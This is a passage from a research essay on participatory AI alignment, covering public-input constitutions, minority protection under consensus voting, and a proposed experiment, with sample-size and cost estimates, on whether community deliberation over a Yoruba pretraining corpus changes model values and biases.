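Zhang and colleagues tested this with two Llama models and the prompts from PRISM. They had GPT-4o pick the answer that better fitted a given value, then trained a model on those choices. They then checked whether the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's. With ordinary answers to choose from, the trained models won about half the time, as they would by chance, even when the answers were PRISM's own, which came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single Llama model to write four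 answers that "represent diverse values". Models trained on choices among those answers won around 70–90% of the time.

In this experiment, the range of options mattered more than the number of models that supplied them. An AI judge made the choices by applying one value consistently, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such choices under favorable conditions. Real people are less consistent, so their choices would probably have a smaller effect.

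Meta used the same method to collect Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see where opinions differ. But participants worked alone and for pay, choosing among answers written by a model. Because the options were more varied, they had more influence over the labels than most data workers do, but they had no say in how Meta or anyone else would use them. The data could be used for a test like Anthropic's, comparing a model trained on these choices with one trained on a developer's usual ones.

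### The majority-rule objection

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, asks whose values should guide a model when its rules can be read in more than one way. One objection to settling this by public vote is that the model may learn a principle that most participants favor but that is bad for a minority. The developer can then claim that the public chose it.

Group-aware consensus is a partial answer, because it lets the smaller opinion group block a statement that the larger one supports. But the method forms these groups from voting patterns, so it protects only minorities that vote together on many subjects. Suppose 10% of participants are disabled, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. If they are spread evenly over the two groups, 90% of each group agrees, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes. An evenly spread minority can't block a statement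 unless it makes up about 15% of participants.

Participants supported a principle about disability that Anthropic's constitution lacked, so the majority was considerate toward at least one minority. It is unknown whether the majority overrode other minorities, because the survey company couldn't supply data on race, and Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy.

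A drawback of the rule is that it leaves contested questions unanswered. Participants split over a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and over the opposite statement, so neither entered the constitution. Many of the principles that did enter are hard to disagree with, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most worthwhile". Huang and colleagues take the low polarization of the votes as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. The low polarization may also reflect how general the statements were, since people can agree that an AI should be fair and still disagree about what a fair answer on abortion would be.

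*OpenAI x DFT* describes an OpenAI-funded process for handling disagreement without a simple vote. In it, 500 Americans considered divisive cases, such as a user asking for advice about abortion, and their values were arranged in a "moral graph" meant to identify the wisest values rather than the most popular. This could give weight to a good idea that few people hold, but it requires a defensible way of deciding which values are wiser, and a minority might object to that decision as strongly as to losing a vote.

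*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that, for models governments build for their own countries, a constitution be drafted, tested, critiqued and refined in repeated rounds that draw on diverse perspectives. A group that objected to a principle could try to have it changed in the next round, although the majority might outvote it again. CoVal records disagreement in its full version, which includes conflicting criteria, while its core version has up to four compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample. In one case, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, and under the core criteria the model should affirm same-sex relationships as equally legitimate. Many parents would welcome that answer, but others would feel that it overrode the beliefs they had asked for help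 explaining.

A record of disagreement doesn't settle how the model should answer that parent. OpenAI has raised the possibility of different default behaviors for people with different values, which would leave fewer questions for one group to decide for everyone. But someone would also have to decide which differences deserve a separate default and which rules should apply to all users. The problem is milder for pretraining text, because a corpus can include newspapers that contradict each other. A community doesn't have to choose between them, but it still has to decide how much of each to include.

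## How to test the claim

A group deciding how much of each newspaper to include in a corpus might choose different proportions after a discussion than before it. Nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical models on both choices to see whether they behave differently. The experiment would be affordable with small models, and researchers have published most of the methods it needs.

### Who chooses, and how

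Suppose researchers gather one pool of text for a Yoruba model, with news, scripture, forum posts, machine-translated pages and English web pages, and every participant chooses from it. They could follow *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for building corpora that gives participants fixed pools of crawled text and trains a model on each submitted dataset with the same recipe.

Nobody can read the whole pool, so participants look at samples, set the share of each source and decide how strict the filters should be. They all get the same software, 10 paid hours and the same number of training tokens to select. The table shows four ways of choosing the data, with invented scores for the resulting models on a Yoruba test.

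| Arm | Who chooses | How | Yoruba score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developers | Each alone | 40 |
| B | Panel members | Each alone | 44 |
| C | The same panel members | Each again, after a discussion | 49 |
| D | Nobody | A program picks documents at random | 35 |

B minus A estimates the effect of who decides, which is 4 points here. C minus B, or 5 points, estimates the effect of discussion. But the people in arm C also had a second attempt and 10 more hours, and either could have improved their choices without any discussion.

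The researchers can correct for this by drawing lots after the first choice. Half the panels discuss, and the other half spend the same hours reconsidering alone. If the panels that reconsidered alone went from 44 to 47, then

effect of discussion = (49 − 44) − (47 − 44) = 2 points

Developers should also choose alone. If they discussed their choices, B minus A would combine the effect of who decides with the effect of discussion. In practice, developers talk to one another, so a larger experiment could let half of the developer groups discuss too.

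The researchers also have to decide in advance how to combine the panel members' choices. Suppose five members want scripture to make up 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 45% of the Yoruba text. After a discussion, they want 10%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. The average has fallen from 20% to 14%, but the median (the middle value) has risen from 10% to 15%. If the researchers chose the rule afterwards, they could report that discussion either reduced or increased the amount of scripture. Using one rule before the discussion and a consensus afterwards would cause a similar problem, because part of the change would come from switching methods.

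A fixed pool makes the comparison fair, but it prevents a community from contributing text that nobody else has. Masakhane's Nigerian team translated its own stories, and the Basque researchers found pages that the standard crawls had missed. DataComp-LM has a second track in which participants may add outside sources, and this experiment could have one too. Its researchers should report the two tracks separately, because the first tests only how well people choose, while the second also tests what they can find.

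Arm D selects data at random to test whether choosing matters at all. If models from arms A, B and C score no better than those from arm D, either the choices made no difference or the test can't detect the difference they made. To tell which, the researchers could train one more model on a corpus without any Yoruba. If the test can't distinguish that model from the others, it isn't worth using.

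Equal training budgets are hard to arrange. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* matched an encyclopedia and a collection of dialogue and other text by number of words, but the second corpus came to 1.37 times as many tokens, so the models trained on it got more training. The paper's main result held when the researchers equalized the training. Using one tokenizer for every arm would help, but if the pool is mostly English, the tokenizer will split Yoruba words into many pieces, so a panel that chose more Yoruba would get less text for the same number of tokens.

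### What to measure

The researchers should publish their list of outcomes before anyone chooses, starting with the corpora. A simple measure of how far two corpora differ is

distance = ½ × the sum, over all sources, of |share in corpus 1 − share in corpus 2|

If one corpus is 40% news, 30% scripture and 30% forum posts, and another is 40%, 10% and 50%, the distance is ½ × (0 + 20 + 20), or 20%. This means that matching the mix of the other corpus would require replacing a fifth of the text.

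Two panels will choose different corpora even if neither discusses anything, so a distance of 20% doesn't by itself show that discussion had an effect. The researchers could shuffle the labels "discussed" and "reconsidered alone" among the panels thousands of times and count how often chance produces a gap between the two groups as large as the real one. They should also list small changes to the corpus that could matter, such as adding texts that argue for a moral view, as Minder and colleagues' comments do.

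For the models, the list should name one main test of coverage and one of values, because if there is no real effect, about one in 20 tests will still show one by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Value scores shift with the wording of the question, so the values test should use several wordings. Panels should also write down what they expect their model to do better, and Yoruba speakers who don't know which model is which should judge its writing, so that a model that is different but no better doesn't count as a success.

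Researchers should run all the tests before and after the same post-training, and they should try more than one post-training method because the choice can change the result. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to answer survey questions like Democrats or like Republicans, then tried to undo it. Further training on example answers split evenly between the parties brought the model back to about neutral. An even split with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left the model's partisan leaning mostly unchanged. A team that used only one method could easily conclude that a panel's influence always disappears, or that it always lasts. The preferences in this study came from earlier post-training, so preferences from pretraining might behave differently.

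Post-training can also move scores in either direction. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that after post-training, the preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. If each arm had its own post-training, such changes could hide an effect of the corpora or be mistaken for one.

### How many models to train

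Two models trained on the same corpus will differ if they start from different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), and this difference can reverse a result. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested a technique that trains a model on artificial bracket languages before real text. In 22 of 48 setups, each run with three seeds, the technique helped in some runs and hurt in others. Bias scores also vary. According to *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between runs with different seeds.

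If seeds were the only source of variation, the number of models per arm would be

models per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between runs / difference to detect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 models per arm (2 × 7.84). Detecting half that difference takes four times as many, or about 63.

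In Yahia and colleagues' results, scores on CrowS-Pairs, the stereotype test that BLOOM's developers used, had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points across ten 410-million-parameter models that differed only in their seed. An experiment with sixteen models per arm could therefore detect a difference of about 1.2 points. For stereotypes about physical appearance alone, the standard deviation was 5.9 points, and the highest and lowest scores were 19 points apart. With one model per arm, a researcher could find a large difference in that category, in either direction, because of the seeds alone.

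Panels vary as well, because another group of Yoruba speakers would choose a somewhat different corpus. With *P* panels and *S* seeds for each, the variance of an arm's average score (the square of its standard deviation) is

variance = σ²(panel) / *P* + σ²(seed) / (*P* × *S*)

where σ²(panel) is the variance between panels and σ²(seed) the variance between seeds. Suppose both are 1. One panel with ten seeds gives 1/1 + 1/10, or 1.1. Ten panels with one seed each give 1/10 + 1/10, or 0.2. Both designs train ten models, but the second gives a much more precise estimate, because extra seeds can't reveal what a different panel would have chosen. BigScience had hundreds of participants, but they built one corpus together, so in this calculation they count as one panel.

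It is fairly reasonable to assume that the two variances are equal. Yahia and colleagues also tested models with a billion parameters trained on 25 different corpora, and their CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.77 points. Each corpus had only one model, so this figure includes variation between seeds. Subtracting the seed variance leaves 1.77² − 1.21², or 1.67, a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between corpora, compared with 1.2 between seeds. This estimate is rough because the two sets of models differed in size and design. Panels choosing from a single pool would probably also differ less than these 25 corpora did.

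With both variances at 1, the total variance per model doubles, so the number of panels needed also doubles, to about 32 per arm with one seed each. The researchers only need to train models on the final choices. Training on the first choices too would let them subtract each panel's starting score, but it would add the noise of a second run. With variances of this size, they would train twice as many models without gaining any precision.

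Post-training results also depend on the random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated one stage of post-training with three seeds and found that some gave a bias score near zero while others gave much higher ones. Averaging the three recovered a stable pattern. But repeating post-training does not replace repeating pretraining, which takes more compute. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that most of the variation in a gender-bias score came from the pretraining seed rather than from later training.

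### What would count for or against the claim

The researchers also have to state in advance what size of difference is too small to matter. Suppose they set the threshold at one standard deviation between seeds, about 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs. With 32 panels per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.69 standard deviations on either side of the measured difference. The table shows how to interpret each possible result for the effect of discussion.

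| Corpora of the two groups | Confidence interval for the models' difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No more different than chance would produce | Not needed | No sign that discussion changes the choice of data |
| Different | Above or below zero throughout | Discussion changes behavior |
| Different | Includes zero and stays within ±1 | Discussion changes the data, but any effect on behavior is too small to matter |
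| Different | Includes zero and extends beyond ±1 | Undecided, and more panels are needed |

A measured difference of 0.1 would give an interval from −0.59 to 0.79, which is good evidence against an effect large enough to matter. A difference of 0.5 would give an interval from −0.19 to 1.19, which is inconclusive, although someone might describe both results as "not significant".

An interval entirely above zero could still include effects too small to matter. A strong result would require the whole interval to be above 1 and the model to change in the way the panels predicted.

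The comparison of developers with panels should be judged separately from the effect of discussion. If panels choose different data from developers and get different models, but discussion adds nothing, a company would do better to hire Yoruba speakers than to organize meetings for them. Advocates of participation could still count that result as a success, but it would be evidence against the narrower claim that deliberation itself changes the model.

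### Small proxy models

Developers often test data on small models before training a large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works by training models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters. Comparing two corpora on models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which would be better for the largest model about 80% of the time, using roughly 2% of the compute.

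Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, so 80% accuracy means about 60 mistakes. Many of these probably involve corpora that are close together, and two panels choosing from the same pool would often produce such corpora. The billion-parameter models were also noisy, with a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 points on most tests. Testing only small models would also miss cases where one corpus overtakes another at a larger size, which Magnusson and colleagues saw frequently.

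How well small models predict the outcome depends on the test. They predicted results on school science questions with little compute, but small models of every size predicted results on a social reasoning test poorly. None of the ten main tests measured values. Minder and colleagues' comments had much less effect on a smaller model trained on less text, so a panel that tested its ideas on a small model could discard some that would have worked on a larger one.

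Stereotypes may be easier to study in short training runs. Yahia and colleagues found that a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model acquired most of its stereotypes within the first 7% of pretraining, and that they changed little afterwards. This doesn't show whether two corpora would rank in the same order when tested with small models as with large ones.

Researchers usually use the same training settings for every corpus to keep the comparison fair, but *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can also make the worse corpus look better. The researchers trained small models on two versions of one web corpus, the second with more duplicates removed. The first version produced better models at one learning rate, but the second did when they raised the rate slightly.

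Their remedy is to train the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 corpora, the resulting ranking correlated at more than 0.95 with the ranking from billion-parameter models whose settings were tuned for each corpus. But they mostly compared how well models predict text, and a model trained at such a low rate may not learn enough to answer questions about values. Tuning the learning rate separately for each arm of the full experiment, with the same tuning budget for all, would be safer.

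Paired-corpus studies take even less compute. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, each corpus was better for one skill, and this held in 38 of 40 comparisons across two seeds. But the size of the gap was unstable. In one setup, the encyclopedia led by 22.6 points with one seed and 5.5 with the other. The simplest of these models took about two hours to train on a single graphics processor. Panels could use similar models to rehearse the experiment, but a model trained on 37 million words is too weak to be of much use for studying values.

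### Continued pretraining and single-source removal

Another option that takes little compute is to continue pretraining an existing model, as in the experiments on African languages. This can miss an effect if the model was already trained on the disputed text, as Mistral 7B may have been on Norwegian newspapers. It can also understate an effect that depends on early exposure, such as the effect of Minder and colleagues' comments, or overstate an effect because the new text comes last in training.

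When a dispute concerns one source, researchers can retrain the model without it, as they have done with websites that opted out of crawling. Yahia and colleagues tested models trained on versions of Dolma, a large open corpus, with different parts missing. StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, also has a neutral score of 50. Flan is a collection of example instructions.

| Version of Dolma | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
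|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Without Reddit | 56.3 | 60.4 |
| Without Flan | 55.3 | 61.4 |
| Without code | 57.1 | 61.6 |

The model trained without Reddit had gender scores closer to 50, meaning less prejudice, on both tests, but its race scores moved in opposite directions. Every overall change in the table is smaller than one standard deviation between seeds, and there was only one model per version, so none of these changes is reliable evidence of an effect.

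Filtering made a much larger difference. The web corpus DCLM scored 59.2 on CrowS-Pairs, and keeping only the 3% that a classifier rated most educational lowered the score to 52.0. A panel that wanted a less stereotyped model might therefore achieve more by discussing the filter than by discussing Reddit.

Removing one source may have no effect on model behavior because other sources contain the same text, like the republished news articles that remained after publishers opted out.

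### Data attribution

Data attribution tries to avoid retraining by estimating from a finished model how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. If it worked well, researchers could calculate how the documents a discussion had added to ROOTS affected BLOOM.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked three methods for ranking training text by its influence on a model against retraining. The researchers removed the sentences that illustrated a grammatical pattern or stated a fact, then trained a new model without them to identify what the original model had learned from them. They then tested whether the methods ranked the same kind of sentences as the most influential.

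For the pattern in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For facts, the figure was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in another. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time, while the best attribution method scored 30%. A panel's effect on values would probably be harder to trace than a fact, because no particular sentence has to state those values.

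A discussion usually adds or removes many documents at once, and adding up their individual scores can be misleading. If a corpus contains two copies of a page, each may score near zero because the other would make up for its loss, so the sum would suggest that removing both is harmless. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, account for such overlaps when they predict the effect of a whole set of documents. Their predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.361 with the ranking after retraining, compared with 0.174 for the best earlier method they tested. A correlation of 0.361 is still far too weak for the predictions to replace retraining, and they tested their method only on models with 50 million parameters.

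### Before-and-after comparisons of real projects

A project that plans to consult a community could save its intended corpus beforehand, then train one small model on that corpus and another on the revised one. This would cost little and involve people with a stake in the result, who may take more care than paid participants in an experiment.

The comparison would not account for changes the developers might have made on their own during the same months. The same doubt applies to Te Hiku Media's spelling fix. A single project would also test only one panel, however many models it trained with different random seeds. But if 20 projects saved their plans in the same format, researchers could at least measure how often a consultation changes a corpus, and by how much.

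### What it would cost

The full experiment needs 128 models, 32 for each of four ways of choosing the training data: by developers, by panels whose members reconsidered alone, by panels that discussed the choices, and at random. The cost of training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens varies widely across published budgets.

Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 hours on H100 processors to train 1,050 models of all sizes. If all of that time had gone into their 75 largest models, each would have taken about 10,900 hours. At the mid-October rate in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), each would have cost at most about $30,000. The largest models needed about 7 × 10²⁰ calculations each, which an H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed could do in about 490 hours, for $1,300.

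Computing for 128 models would therefore cost between about $170,000 and $3.8 million. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, it would cost 29% more.

Paying participants would cost about as much as an efficient set of training runs, or more. The experiment needs 64 panels and 32 groups of developers. If each has five people working 20 hours, at $30 an hour for panel members and $100 for developers, the total is $512,000. Training two models per panel instead of one would give the same precision with 24 panels per arm instead of 32, which is worthwhile if models are cheap to train or Yoruba speakers are hard to recruit.

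Repeating the experiment at BLOOM's size would be too expensive. Le Scao and colleagues had a budget of a million hours on A100 processors, which are older than H100s. At the H100 price, one model would cost at most $2.7 million, and 128 would cost at most $350 million. Training just two large models, one on a typical corpus from the panels that discussed and one on a typical corpus from the panels that didn't, would cost up to $5.5 million. This could reveal a very large effect that didn't appear in the small models, but not whether another pair of panels would have produced the same effect.

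The researchers could limit the risk by running the panels before training any models. If the panels that discussed their choices picked much the same corpora as those that didn't, the researchers would have spent about half a million dollars and could avoid the cost of training models to compare the corpora.
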